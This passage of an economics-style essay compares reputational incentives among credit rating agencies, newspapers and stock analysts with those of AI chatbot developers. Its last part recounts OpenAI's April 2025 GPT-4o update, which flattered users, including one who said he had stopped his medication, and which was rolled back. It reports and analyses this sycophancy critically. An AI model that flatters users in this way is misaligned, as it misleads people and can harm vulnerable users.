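Mathis and colleagues' main result is that reputation keeps an agency honest only if a large enough share of its income comes from sources other than rating complex products. In the same example, a truthful agency that investors fully trust earns an average of 50 per period from complex products. Suppose it also earns 17 per period from ordinary bonds, and would lose that too if investors caught it lying. Its future income is then worth slightly more than the fee of 100, so it always tells the truth. A quarter of its income from other work is therefore enough. If lies take longer to discover and δ is only 0.4, two-thirds of its income must come from other work.

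The change in Moody's income was consistent with the theory. Structured finance brought in more revenue than traditional ratings from 2005 to 2007, although over 1998–2010 as a whole it averaged 32.2% of revenue and traditional ratings averaged 47.6%. Mathis and colleagues also found that the share of subprime mortgage securities rated AAA rose over the eight years before their paper, after allowing for other factors.

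This evidence is suggestive, but an agency that sincerely believed house prices couldn't fall might also have given more AAA ratings. Moody's still earned a good deal from rating ordinary bonds during the boom. The risk of losing that income would have discouraged Moody's from inflating mortgage ratings only if companies and governments were likely to stop buying its bond ratings because it had misjudged mortgages. The major agencies remained very powerful after the crisis, so this threat was probably weak.

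Some dispute that having issuers pay the agencies was the problem. In Cole and Cooley's model (*Rating Agencies*, 2014), reputation ensures that ratings reflect sound assessments even when issuers pay for them. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro, in *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, point out that the value of a reputation varies with changing conditions such as fee income and how often securities default. Reputation may have kept ratings sound in quieter decades and stopped doing so when mortgage securities became so profitable.

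### Rivals, popular opinion and new products

People often respond to poor-quality ratings by calling for more competition, and a US law of 2006 tried to make it easier for new agencies to enter the market. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, studied Fitch's growth into a serious rival to Moody's and S&P, using Fitch's market share to measure how much competition the two larger agencies faced. As competition increased, ratings became more favourable to issuers and less informative.

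Lo's model offers an explanation. A rival forces an agency to cut its prices for good projects, which are its main source of future profit. But the agency gains as much as before from lying about a bad project. In the deterrence condition given earlier, L falls while g stays the same.

Competition can also raise standards. Jeon and Lovo cite a study of insurance ratings, a market where A. M. Best was the only agency until S&P entered with stricter standards. Lo also cites research on ordinary products, where competition improves quality because disappointed customers can switch sellers. Who chooses the seller may matter most. Issuers choose the rating agency, and they usually want a high grade. If people who wanted accuracy chose instead, competition might make the agencies more careful.

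*Market Power and Reputational Concerns in the Ratings Industry* (Mariano, 2012) argues that a rating agency may give inaccurate ratings even without a conflict of interest, because it wants to look competent. In the model, the agency knows whether its private information is precise or unreliable, but investors don't. If the information is unreliable and contradicts a strongly held public opinion, the agency may ignore the information and give the rating everyone expects.

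Suppose investors think a security has a 90% chance of being good, and the agency's analysis, which is right 70% of the time, suggests it is bad. The chance that the security is good is still 79%. An agency that wants to avoid an obvious mistake will call it good, and investors never hear the warning. Mariano suggests that something similar happened with mortgage securities, which few people fully understood but many considered safe. High ratings matched what investors expected and made the agencies look as though they understood the products.

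In the same model, an agency facing competition may contradict public opinion more often to suggest that it has precise information, or it may give more good ratings because a bad one could prompt the issuer to hire a rival. Mariano writes in VoxEU that worrying about reputation is different from worrying about reliable ratings. It is hard to tell how much this contributed to the crisis, because an agency that followed popular opinion and one that inflated ratings for money would have given the same AAA grades.

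Hunt offers a simpler explanation for why reputation fails with new products. An agency that has never rated a product has no reputation for rating it well, so it loses nothing in that market by rating it badly. Its reputation for other ratings might suffer, but if the new market is large enough, the fees make up for the damage. Investors may still reasonably rely on the new ratings, as long as agencies rate most new products well.

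Hunt proposes making agencies hand over their profits from rating new products if the ratings prove poor, unless they warned investors beforehand that the ratings were poor. This would take away the profit from a bad rating without relying on investors to punish the agency later.

Banks had been selling mortgage securities in tranches since the 1980s, but subprime ones, backed by loans to riskier borrowers, became important only in the 2000s. The agencies' long record of very low defaults on structured products came from different loans and better times. That record may have been worse than having no record, because it gave investors a reason to trust the new ratings.

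### Customers who had to use ratings

All of these explanations assume that investors value accuracy and would stop using an agency they no longer trusted. Frank Partnoy, a law professor, challenged that assumption in *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets* (1999), almost a decade before the crisis. He observed that the agencies had grown more prosperous and more important since the mid-1970s even though their ratings had become less informative, which is the opposite of what a theory based on reputational capital would predict.

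Partnoy's explanation was regulation. In 1936, US regulators limited national banks to bonds with an investment-grade rating. From 1975, the SEC used ratings, but only from agencies it had approved, to decide how much capital brokers needed. Regulators later applied similar rules to money market funds and insurers. A high grade from an approved agency therefore opened a bond to buyers who otherwise could not hold it or would have found it more expensive to hold. Partnoy calls this access a "regulatory licence", and an issuer would pay for it even if nobody believed the rating was accurate.

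The SEC's approval of a fourth agency, Dominion Bond Rating Service, in 2003 offers some evidence for this. Jeon and Lovo describe a study by Kisgen and Strahan, who found that Dominion's ratings began to affect the interest rates on the bonds it rated after the approval. The effect was strongest around the line between investment grade and junk, where the rules matter most. If investors had cared only about Dominion's skill, approval should have made little difference, although some investors may have taken it as a sign of quality.

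Professional investors could also benefit from inflated ratings. A fund manager who may buy only investment-grade bonds can earn a higher return by choosing riskier ones that still carry the right grade. Löffler offers this as a possible explanation for a pattern in Moody's share price. The shares fell by an average of 0.41% when Moody's reversed a rating change it had made in the previous three months, but they did not fall consistently when a company with an investment-grade rating defaulted. Löffler also suggests that investors may have overestimated how much a reversal reveals about rating quality.

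Professionals who invest other people's money do not necessarily care whether a rating is accurate. If every fund relied on the same AAA rating, a manager who bought the bond had done what was expected, and the clients bore most of the loss if the bond failed.

Jeon and Lovo think the reputational and regulatory accounts both contain some truth. After the crisis, the agencies lost much of their reputational capital but remained very powerful, as Partnoy's theory would predict. In 2010, the US Congress ordered regulators to stop relying on ratings. Demand for ratings did not disappear, partly because many private contracts and investment guidelines also refer to them. *The Design and Business Models of Financial Ratings* (Chaigneau and Sahuguet, 2026) notes that, more than a decade later, issuers still typically pay for ratings.

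### Ratings that investors pay for

A few agencies kept charging investors. They are the closest thing in finance to a seller of candid advice to buyers who need accuracy, because a subscriber who relies on an overly generous rating may lose money. The best known is Egan-Jones, which the SEC approved around the time of the crisis, along with two smaller agencies, Realpoint and LACE Financial. All three relied mainly on subscribers at the time.

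Some evidence suggests that an agency paid by investors can improve its rivals' ratings. The economist Han Xia found that S&P's ratings became more responsive to companies' credit risk after Egan-Jones started covering those companies. Becker and Milbourn had found that competition from Fitch, which issuers pay, made ratings worse. The contrast suggests that a rival helps when its customers want accurate ratings, perhaps because its ratings make the other agency's errors easier to see. Piccolo and Shapiro (2022), in *Credit Ratings and Market Information*, find a similar effect in a model where investors trade credit risk after an agency publishes its rating. When trading is better informed, prices reveal the agency's errors more clearly, which gives it more reason to be accurate.

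But subscribers never became the industry's main source of income. Ratings are easy to pass on, so many investors can benefit from one that only a few have paid for. This had already helped to end the earlier subscription model. Subscribers also don't always want accurate ratings. An investor who already owns a bond may dislike a downgrade, and a fund manager may prefer a generous grade for the reasons Löffler gives. Investors could buy a second opinion before the crisis, but this did not stop the large agencies from rating trillions of dollars of mortgage securities.

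### Which conditions apply to AI developers

Reputation failed to restrain the rating agencies under a combination of conditions. Issuers paid for the ratings, complex products provided much of the income, errors took years to emerge, regulation kept customers from leaving, and the products had never been through a crisis. AI developers face some of these conditions but not all.

Captive customers are the factor least relevant to AI. No regulator requires anyone to consult a chatbot, and a dissatisfied user can switch to a rival within minutes. Habit and affection may keep some users from leaving, but they are weaker than a legal rule. If Partnoy is right that regulation was the main reason the agencies survived, the rating crisis is weaker evidence about AI than it first appears.

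Delay is likely to be a worse problem for some uses of AI. A bond either pays or defaults, and anyone can look up who rated it. The mortgage securities also failed together, which turned many separate errors into a public scandal. When someone ends a friendship on a chatbot's advice, no event comparable to a default shows whether the advice was bad.

Hunt's argument about new products partly applies to AI. Developers release new models often, so a good record with one model is only limited evidence about the next. People also keep finding new uses for chatbots, and an assistant that earned trust by answering factual questions may be less reliable when someone asks about their marriage. But users can test a new model on questions whose answers they already know, which investors couldn't do with a thirty-year mortgage.

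The share of income that depends on accuracy also matters for AI developers, and it varies between them. But selling mostly to careful businesses would not be enough to protect consumers. In Mathis and colleagues' model, income from ordinary bonds keeps a rating agency honest because the agency loses that income when investors catch it lying about complex products. A developer that sells separate versions to businesses and consumers might keep its business customers after a scandal about the warmer consumer version, in which case its reputation with businesses would do little to restrain flattery elsewhere.

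The biggest difference is who pays. A bond's issuer pays for the rating and benefits from a generous one, while the investor bears the loss. A chatbot subscriber pays for the answer, enjoys the flattery and suffers much of the harm if the advice is bad. Reputation could therefore work better for chatbots than it did for ratings, since the person harmed can cancel. But investors had no reason to like the rating on a bond that lost them money, whereas users often like a flattering answer and, in the experiments on political chatbots, thought it was unbiased. Such users may keep paying and recommend the assistant to friends as honest.

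## Newspapers and stock analysts: when reputation rewards agreement

Careful people can also mistake an agreeable source for an honest one. People who can't check a report can reasonably judge its source by whether the report fits what they already know. If a stranger says it snowed in Cairo last July, most people will doubt him. A source that wants to be trusted therefore has a reason to report what its audience expects, so concern for reputation, which is supposed to restrain flattery, can also produce it.

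Economists have worked out how reputation can reward newspapers for agreeing with their readers. Research on stock analysts adds evidence on the related hope that customers who can recognise slanted advice will keep advisers honest for those who can't.

### Why readers trust a newspaper that agrees with them

In a 2006 article on media bias and reputation, the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro compared news reports of a 2003 battle in the Iraqi city of Samarra. Fox News, the *New York Times* and Al Jazeera gave very different impressions of it, mostly by choosing which facts to emphasise. Gentzkow and Shapiro showed that slant can arise even when owners don't push their own politics and readers want only accurate news, not confirmation of their views.

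Suppose a reader thinks it 80% likely that the local mayor is innocent of taking bribes. The local paper is either good and always right, or poor and right 60% of the time. The reader considers these equally likely and assumes that the paper prints what it believes.

A good paper would report A 80% of the time, because that is how often the reader expects A to be true. A poor paper would report A 56% of the time: 48% when A is true and the paper gets it right, and 8% when B is true and the paper gets it wrong. A good paper is therefore more likely than a poor one to report A, so a reader who reasons correctly would respond to a report of A by raising their belief that the paper is good from 50% to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.56), or about 59%. A good paper would report B 20% of the time and a poor one 44%, so the same reader would respond to a report of B by lowering that belief from 50% to 31%.

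Now suppose the paper knows that the mayor is guilty. If the truth never comes out, reporting guilt leaves the paper with about half the trust it would have earned by reporting innocence. If a court later convicts the mayor, the reader's trust in a paper that reported guilt rises to 62.5%, while trust in one that reported innocence falls to zero, because a good paper is never wrong.

If p is the chance of such a confirmation, the paper's expected trust is 62.5p + 31.25(1 − p) if it reports guilt and 58.8(1 − p) if it reports innocence. The truth is better for its reputation only if p is above about 31%. The table shows how this threshold changes with the reader's confidence.

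| Reader's confidence in A | Trust after a report of A | Trust after a report of B | Chance of confirmation above which reporting B pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 80% | 59% | 31% | 31% |
| 95% | 62% | 11% | 45% |
| 99% | 62% | 2% | 49% |

The most confident readers are the riskiest to contradict, and they would also learn the most from a correction when they are wrong.

The example assumes that readers take every report as sincere. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, readers know that weaker papers are tempted to slant the news, and they allow for it. They therefore trust an unwelcome report more, because a paper that only wanted to please would not have printed it. This limits the slant but doesn't remove it. If nobody can ever check the story about the mayor, and good papers always print the truth, a poor paper will suppress about 55% of the stories in which its evidence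 points to guilt, so it clears the mayor 80% of the time, as often as a good paper would. The slant then does nothing for its reputation, because the reader's trust stays at 50% whatever it prints, but the reader has lost some of the news. Gentzkow and Shapiro concluded that bias can leave everyone in the market worse off.

They predicted from the model that bias should be weaker where readers later get independent evidence of what was true, and that competition between independently owned outlets can reduce bias, because a rival's report may expose a false one. They presented evidence from news coverage that was consistent with both predictions.

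### What the model changes for AI

In the deterrence condition given earlier, g < p × δ^d × L, reputation appears only on the right, as something a developer could lose. Under Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, some of it also belongs on the left, as something the developer gains by flattering, because agreeing with users who can't check an answer immediately increases their trust. A developer that cares more about its reputation therefore has more to gain from flattery as well as more to lose.

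The earlier table assumed a 5% chance that someone notices bad personal advice and blames the assistant. If a user is 80% sure of something false, and their trust works like the newspaper reader's, they will end up with average trust of 33% in an assistant that corrects them and 56% in one that agrees. People's trust in the validating chatbot in Rathje and colleagues' experiments fits this pattern, although their enjoyment of the validation could also explain it.

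A chatbot can match its audience more closely than a newspaper can, because users often reveal their leaning in the question itself. A newspaper prints the same story for all its readers, so it can suit only their typical view. Competition may also expose less slant among chatbots than among newspapers. The café owner could ask a second assistant about the new shop, but all 54 models that Conlon and Schwardmann checked gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. If both assistants agreed with the owner, the second answer would look like independent confirmation.

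However, an assistant that has already earned trust risks less by being candid. If the newspaper reader is initially 90% sure that the paper is good, an unwelcome report lowers this only to 80%, and reporting the truth benefits the paper once the chance of confirmation exceeds about 12%. People ask chatbots many questions whose answers they can check, and a good record on those could protect an assistant's reputation when it disagrees with them about something they can't check. Whether users carry trust over in this way is uncertain, as it was for investors when rating agencies moved into new products.

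### Investors who discount advice and investors who follow it

In the newspaper example, all readers are equally unable to check whether a story is accurate. Investors differ much more in skill, and stock analysts advise skilled and unskilled investors at the same time.

Sell-side analysts work for brokerages and investment banks. They publish recommendations on the shares of a set of companies, usually on a five-step scale from "strong sell" to "strong buy". Reputation gives them a reason to be accurate, but they also have reasons to be generous. Optimism brings in more trading commission, because anyone can act on advice to buy, while advice to sell is useful mainly to people who already own the shares. Company managers sometimes cut off analysts who rate them poorly. An analyst's bank may also earn fees by helping the company issue shares or bonds, and researchers then call the analyst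 "affiliated".

Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2004), in *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?*, matched 173,950 analyst recommendations on companies listed on the New York Stock Exchange with trading records from 1993 to 2002. Fewer than 5% of the recommendations advised selling. Affiliated analysts gave more favorable recommendations than other analysts, even when the comparison included only companies that had recently issued shares or bonds.

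To find out who believed this advice, they compared trades of up to $20,000, which mostly come from individuals, with trades above $50,000, which mostly come from institutions such as pension funds. The split is imperfect, but they based the cut-offs on older trades in which the traders' identities were known. They then measured whether each group was unusually keen to buy or sell on the day of a recommendation and the next trading day. The table gives the results for unaffiliated analysts.

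| Recommendation | Large traders | Small traders |
|---|---|---|
| Strong buy | Bought | Bought, about twice as strongly |
| Buy | No clear reaction | Bought |
| Hold | Sold | No clear reaction |
| Sell or strong sell | Sold | Sold |

Large traders behaved as if every recommendation were one step too high, while small traders took them literally. Large traders discounted a "buy" or "strong buy" further when it came from an affiliated analyst, but small traders reacted to it as they did to one from any other analyst.

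A portfolio that exactly followed affiliated analysts' recommendations fell 17.8% behind the market over a year, while one that followed unaffiliated analysts fell 4.5% behind. Large trades earned 4–5% a year more than small ones, although institutions have other advantages that could explain part of the difference.

Malmendier and Shanthikumar accept that small investors' difficulty in telling which analysts were affiliated matters, but it can't explain why these investors ignored the general optimism, which anyone could have noticed from the scarcity of "sell" ratings. Some brokerages never helped companies issue securities, so their independence was easy to see, and their analysts were the least optimistic. Yet small investors did not react unusually to their recommendations. A brokerage that hoped to win these customers through candour would have had trouble getting their attention.

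Share prices are public, so investors had much of the independent evidence that should reduce bias in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model. But a share can fall for many reasons, so one bad recommendation proves little about the analyst. Investors would have had to track many recommendations to judge an analyst, and small investors had less time and training to do that. How easily errors are noticed therefore depends on the customer as well as the product.

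More competition didn't clearly help either. The more analysts covered a company, the more the affiliated ones inflated their recommendations. This is only a correlation, and companies that attract many analysts may also offer banks more business. Still, one would expect the opposite if small investors were comparing analysts' opinions to spot the overly optimistic ones.

### When institutions restrain analysts for everyone

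Large investors protected themselves by reading "buy" as "hold", and they may also have made analysts more careful. Ljungqvist, Marston and colleagues (2005), in *Conflicts of Interest in Sell-side Research*, point out that institutions can reward analysts they trust. Their votes for the best analysts in *Institutional Investor* magazine's annual poll affect analysts' pay and careers, and they tend to direct their trading commissions to brokers with useful research. An analyst should therefore be more reluctant to mislead people about a company that pension funds own than about one owned mostly by individuals.

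They tested this on 6,337 companies and analysts at 16 large investment banks from 1994 to 2000. The data contained 230,268 observations, each recording one analyst's view of one company in one quarter. For each, they compared the analyst's recommendation with the median among analysts covering the company, so a positive difference meant the analyst was more optimistic than the median.

The same analyst was more cautious about companies with higher institutional ownership. Ljungqvist and colleagues report that when institutional ownership is 22 percentage points (one standard deviation) lower, the chance of an above-consensus recommendation rises by six percentage points from a base of 24%. That rise looks too large, because their coefficient for the same estimate implies only about 0.6 points. In another estimate, going from no institutional ownership to complete institutional ownership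 lowers a recommendation by 0.07 of a step, while having the analyst's bank as the company's exclusive partner for issuing shares raises it by 0.09. Both effects are statistically clear but small, and few companies are near either extreme of ownership.

Analysts also forecast earnings more accurately for companies with more institutional owners, and changed their recommendations sooner after a severe fall in the share price. For the sharpest falls, they took 4.3 days longer when institutional ownership was one standard deviation lower. In one version of the analysis, ownership by the 100 largest institutions had more than twice the effect of ownership by smaller ones, as one would expect if analysts cared most about the customers with the most votes and commissions.

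Analysts choose which companies to cover, so the pattern could reflect those choices instead of pressure from institutions. But the pattern was at least as strong among the largest companies in each industry, which analysts at big banks can hardly avoid covering. It also persisted when the researchers directly modelled how analysts choose companies.

This is some evidence that buyers who care about accuracy can help other customers. Institutions weren't trying to protect anyone, but individuals who owned shares in the same company received the same, slightly less optimistic recommendation.

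Skilled customers don't always have a strong reason to demand this, though. If analysts inflate every recommendation by one step, an institution can subtract a step. It can no longer tell "buy" from "strong buy" if both become "strong buy", but a predictable bias harms it far less than it harms someone who takes the words literally. An institution that already owns a share may also prefer a generous rating, like the fund managers who welcomed generous credit ratings.

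### When analysts send two messages

Analysts can also give skilled customers better information without correcting the recommendation that everyone sees, for example through earnings forecasts, which are harder for amateurs to interpret. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007), in *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?*, found that small investors tended to buy after a new forecast whether the analyst had raised or cut it, while large investors bought after increases and sold after cuts. An analyst could therefore use an inflated recommendation to encourage small investors while keeping the forecast realistic for large ones.

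An analyst who is sincerely too optimistic about a company should issue both optimistic recommendations and optimistic forecasts. To test this, the study compared recommendations and forecasts that the same analyst issued for the same company on the same day. The two had no significant relationship among unaffiliated analysts, but affiliated analysts tended to pair more optimistic recommendations with more pessimistic forecasts. For affiliated analysts, an increase of one standard deviation in the recommendation's optimism was associated with a forecast 59% more pessimistic than the group's average.

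This is good evidence that some affiliated analysts knew their recommendations were too high, but their motive is less certain. Managers like both high recommendations and low forecasts, because the company can then announce earnings that beat the forecasts. An analyst who only wanted to please managers might therefore issue both without thinking about investors. Malmendier and Shanthikumar think the two motives reinforce each other.

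Their estimate of how common the practice is should also be read with some caution. They subtracted each forecast's optimism from that of the matching recommendation and treated a positive difference as a sign of deliberate distortion. In their main sample, 56% of the differences were positive, but chance alone could make about half of them positive, so this doesn't show that most analysts were deceiving anyone. The persistence of the pattern is more convincing, since analysts with a positive difference for a company had a 62% chance of another the next time, compared with 49% for the others.

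They also found that institutional ownership did not predict less of this behaviour. That is compatible with the results of Ljungqvist and colleagues, who looked only at recommendations. Institutions might make recommendations slightly more cautious without closing the gap between an analyst's recommendations and forecasts.

Analysts seem to face little reputational penalty for pairing high recommendations with low forecasts. Li and Xing (2019), in *The cost of speaking in two tongues*, found that analysts who did this sacrificed some forecast accuracy, but that it helped them stay at the same firm or avoid demotion the following year.

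An analyst can also speak to a fund manager privately. In *Do Sell-Side Analysts Say “Buy” While Whispering “Sell”?*, Hirshleifer, Shi and Wu (2024) looked for cases where an analyst publicly recommended a share while fund managers connected to that analyst sold it. They theorise that the analyst publicly rates both good and mediocre companies favourably, then tells the managers which are which. The managers can buy the good ones and sell the mediocre ones before prices reflect the difference.

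Nobody recorded these conversations, and a fund manager might sell a recommended share for many other reasons, so Hirshleifer and colleagues looked at how the managers later traded and voted. The more often managers had sold shares that an analyst was publicly recommending, the more likely they were to vote for that analyst in star-analyst contests. The recommended shares that the voting managers bought also did better than those they sold. We would expect both results if analysts had given the managers better information than the public and the managers had voted for them in return.

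If this interpretation is right, it weakens the case for relying on institutions to protect other investors. Ljungqvist and colleagues treated votes as a reward for candid public research, but managers can also vote for analysts who are candid only with them. An analyst can then build an excellent reputation among the people best able to judge the research while still misleading everyone else.

In a 2002 settlement with New York's attorney general, the ten largest investment banks agreed to separate research from investment banking and paid $1.4 billion. This weakened one reason for analysts to please companies, but they still had reasons to tell small and large investors different things.

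AI developers can segment their customers more easily than analysts can, because they can do it openly. But their skilled customers' interests differ from a fund manager's. A manager who is selling a share gains when bad advice leads less informed investors to buy it. A bank that buys a candid assistant gains nothing when a café owner gets a flattering one, so it has no reason to oppose candour for everyone, but it also has little reason to pay for it. Consumers would benefit from the bank's demands mainly if the developer found it cheaper or simpler to give them the same assistant as the bank.

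## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: a scandal and a rollback

Consumers, like banks, can demand candour from AI companies. In April 2025, their public complaints led OpenAI to withdraw a flattering version of ChatGPT within days. The episode is the best evidence that scandal can restrain flattery, because OpenAI gave up a version that users had preferred in its own tests.

### From the A/B test to the rollback

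*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is the fullest outside account, a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. GPT-4o was then ChatGPT's default model, and engineers had built many candidates for its next update. They narrowed these to a handful that scored well on intelligence and safety, then A/B tested them on some users. The winner was a version that staff came to call HH. Four employees said that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

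HH also went through what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which staff talk to a model and judge how it feels to use. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language. The team set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem, but OpenAI launched HH anyway.

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Chief executive Sam Altman announced that the update had improved both the model's intelligence and its personality. The same day, an X user wrote that the model had been "feeling very yes-man like lately", and Altman agreed and promised a fix, according to The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.' Here's why* (2025).

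Users soon shared absurd examples. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Another claimed to have saved a toaster instead of three cows and two cats, and ChatGPT seemed to reassure them, according to Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025). Some were more worrying. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

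On Sunday 27 April, Altman wrote that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the model "too sycophant-y and annoying", as Fortune reported. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. It published a short explanation on Tuesday and a longer one on Friday 2 May.

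OpenAI knew about the tone team's objection before the launch, so it probably changed its mind between Friday and Sunday because of the public reaction. The company may have feared for its reputation, or the complaints may have shown staff that HH was worse than they had realised. Someone who had seen HH gush over an outline might not have guessed how it would respond to a person who had stopped taking medication.

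### The reward from thumbs-up clicks

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, which score replies for things like correctness, safety and whether users like them. For HH, the April update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy under control.

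As a made-up example, suppose the main signal gives a candid reply 1.0 and a flattering one 0.7, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.4 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal counts for a quarter of the total, the candid reply wins by 0.85 to 0.75. If it counts for half, the flattering reply wins by 0.80 to 0.70. Two changes that favour flattery could therefore each look harmless alone but together make the flattering reply win. OpenAI thinks roughly this happened. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

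Thumbs data also differ from the ratings that developers usually collect. A paid rater often compares two replies to somebody else's message, but a user who clicks thumbs-up on praise for a business plan usually wrote the plan. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggested that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the reply. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert quotes this remark in a post on the episode, *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025), and wonders who regularly clicks thumbs-up. People click thumbs-down out of frustration, but those who click thumbs-up may be an unusual group.

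The system prompt may have contributed too. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator posted what appeared to be the prompts from before and after the fix, according to Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*. The earlier prompt included the instruction "try to match the user's vibe", and the later one "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". But a new prompt can't easily remove a habit that training has built into a model, as the former Microsoft executive Mikhail Parakhin pointed out in The Decoder (2025). That would explain why OpenAI then replaced the whole model.

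### Why the tests didn't stop it

OpenAI's published rules for its models already prohibited sycophancy, but its launch process didn't measure it. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI's safety tests, which could block a launch, mostly covered harm that a malicious user might cause. Its other automated tests covered areas such as maths, coding and personality, and HH did well on them.

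The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the mistake because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. A model trained to earn thumbs-up clicks should do well on such a test even if its answers haven't improved.

OpenAI says that some human testers felt the model was "slightly off", but that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing. This is hard to reconcile with the Slack channel that three employees described to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The channel may have been separate from the formal testing, or OpenAI may have described events too favorably to itself. In both accounts, OpenAI received a warning from people but followed its metrics, which were favorable.

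The software developer Simon Willison (2025) called this the biggest mistake of the launch. Lambert is more sympathetic, since AI researchers spend their careers learning to trust measurements over gut feeling, and probably had hundreds of signals showing that HH was better. He also rejects the theory, popular among some of his colleagues, that OpenAI flattered users on purpose and stopped only because they objected. The people who train models' behaviour at the leading companies told him they weren't thinking about keeping users engaged. But a company can select for flattery without anyone deciding to, and the people who ran the product did pay attention to engagement. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April 2025 the share of users who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure at OpenAI.

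### How users could prefer what the public mocked

Users may have preferred HH in the A/B test for reasons other than its flattery, which could explain how it won the test and still became a joke within a weekend. OpenAI had also been trying to improve its science, coding and memory, and Altman said that the recent updates had "some very good parts". Lambert speculates that HH may have been a better assistant for most purposes and a bad one only for personal reflection and debate. The A/B test therefore doesn't contradict Conlon and Schwardmann, who changed only the amount of flattery and found no preference for more. OpenAI hasn't published how large HH's advantage was or how much of it came from praise.

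An A/B test also reports averages, which can hide a group of annoyed users that is small but large enough to cause a scandal. If 90% of users slightly preferred HH and 1% couldn't stand it, it would probably win the test. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so 1% would be five million people. The complaints came from what Hill and Valentino-DeVries call OpenAI's "most vocal users", who probably use chatbots a lot and recognise their habits.

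Screenshots also let the public compare ChatGPT's praise across conversations. A user who is told that their idea is brilliant sees only their own conversation, and the idea might be brilliant. Someone scrolling through screenshots sees the same praise for a café that serves soggy cereal, and realises that it means nothing. Goldman, a reporter at *Fortune*, admits that ChatGPT's compliments on an outline felt good until she began to wonder whether it would ever tell her that her ideas were second-rate.

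Many of the shared examples were deliberate tests. People invented situations in which the sensible answer was obvious, so readers could see at once that the response was wrong and that OpenAI was responsible. A screenshot of the café owner's conversation from the first section would not have become popular, because opening a second café might be a good idea.

OpenAI first said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. This can't be the full explanation, because people complained almost immediately. Some may already have been tired of the March version, but the speed of the reaction suggests that the main problem was which users OpenAI had asked and what it had asked them, more than how long it had waited for their feedback.

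### What the scandal cost OpenAI

There seem to be no public figures for any users, revenue or enterprise contracts that OpenAI lost because of the update. ChatGPT grew from 500 million weekly users in late April to more than 700 million by the end of July, according to *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by economists inside and outside OpenAI. The study also found that daily messages per active user had grown consistently among both older and newer customers. Bain cites a sample from the market intelligence firm Sensor Tower in which prompts rose by nearly 70% between January and June.

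A small loss could easily go unnoticed in these figures. Chatterji and colleagues averaged message numbers over 90 days, so a bad week would barely change the average, and new image-generation features had caused a burst of activity around the same time. They also left out business plans, so their data provide no evidence about enterprise customers. Unlike Moody's in 2008, OpenAI had no publicly traded shares that could have fallen.

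A small loss wouldn't prove that the threat had no effect. A company that fixes a problem in four days should expect to keep most of its customers, and it may have acted quickly because it feared losing them. In terms of the deterrence condition, OpenAI acted as if the expected loss from keeping HH exceeded g, even though it had already measured part of g as more frequent visits. But other developers could learn only from what they saw, which was that OpenAI had an embarrassing week and kept growing.

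### What OpenAI changed and what it kept

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing and let some volunteers try updates early. It also said it would treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a launch, even if A/B tests looked good. That last rule matters most because it would have stopped the HH update if staff had applied it to the tone team's objection.

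Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that work on sycophancy tests had already begun and that the scandal made it urgent. Georgetown Law noted that by the end of July 2025, OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification. It is easier for outsiders to check whether OpenAI keeps its promise to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. OpenAI had said little about HH beforehand because it expected the change to be minor.

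OpenAI rolled back only one update. It restored a version from late March called GG and described its responses as "more balanced". But Altman, its chief executive, had called the last couple of updates too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. OpenAI didn't go back further because it would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. The rollback therefore removed about a month's worth of added flattery, and hundreds of millions of people went back to using GG.

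In March, Altman and other OpenAI leaders had already received a wave of emails from some of the people this flattery affected most. Rather than complaining, they said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said the emails alerted the company to a new kind of behaviour. At the time, OpenAI wasn't searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

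In November, seven months after the rollback, Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The first of several lawsuits over such harm had been filed three months earlier. Serious private harm thus took much longer to become public than trivial examples of flattery, such as the cereal joke. The cases don't show how often flattery causes a crisis, and some began before the April update.

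Someone who talks to ChatGPT for many hours a day looks like a very satisfied customer in OpenAI's usage statistics. OpenAI and MIT had studied 981 people who used ChatGPT for a month, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused this, since lonely people may talk to chatbots more. Either way, a higher rate of returning users, which had helped HH win its A/B test, is poor evidence that a model is good for people.

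### Conspicuous and subtle flattery

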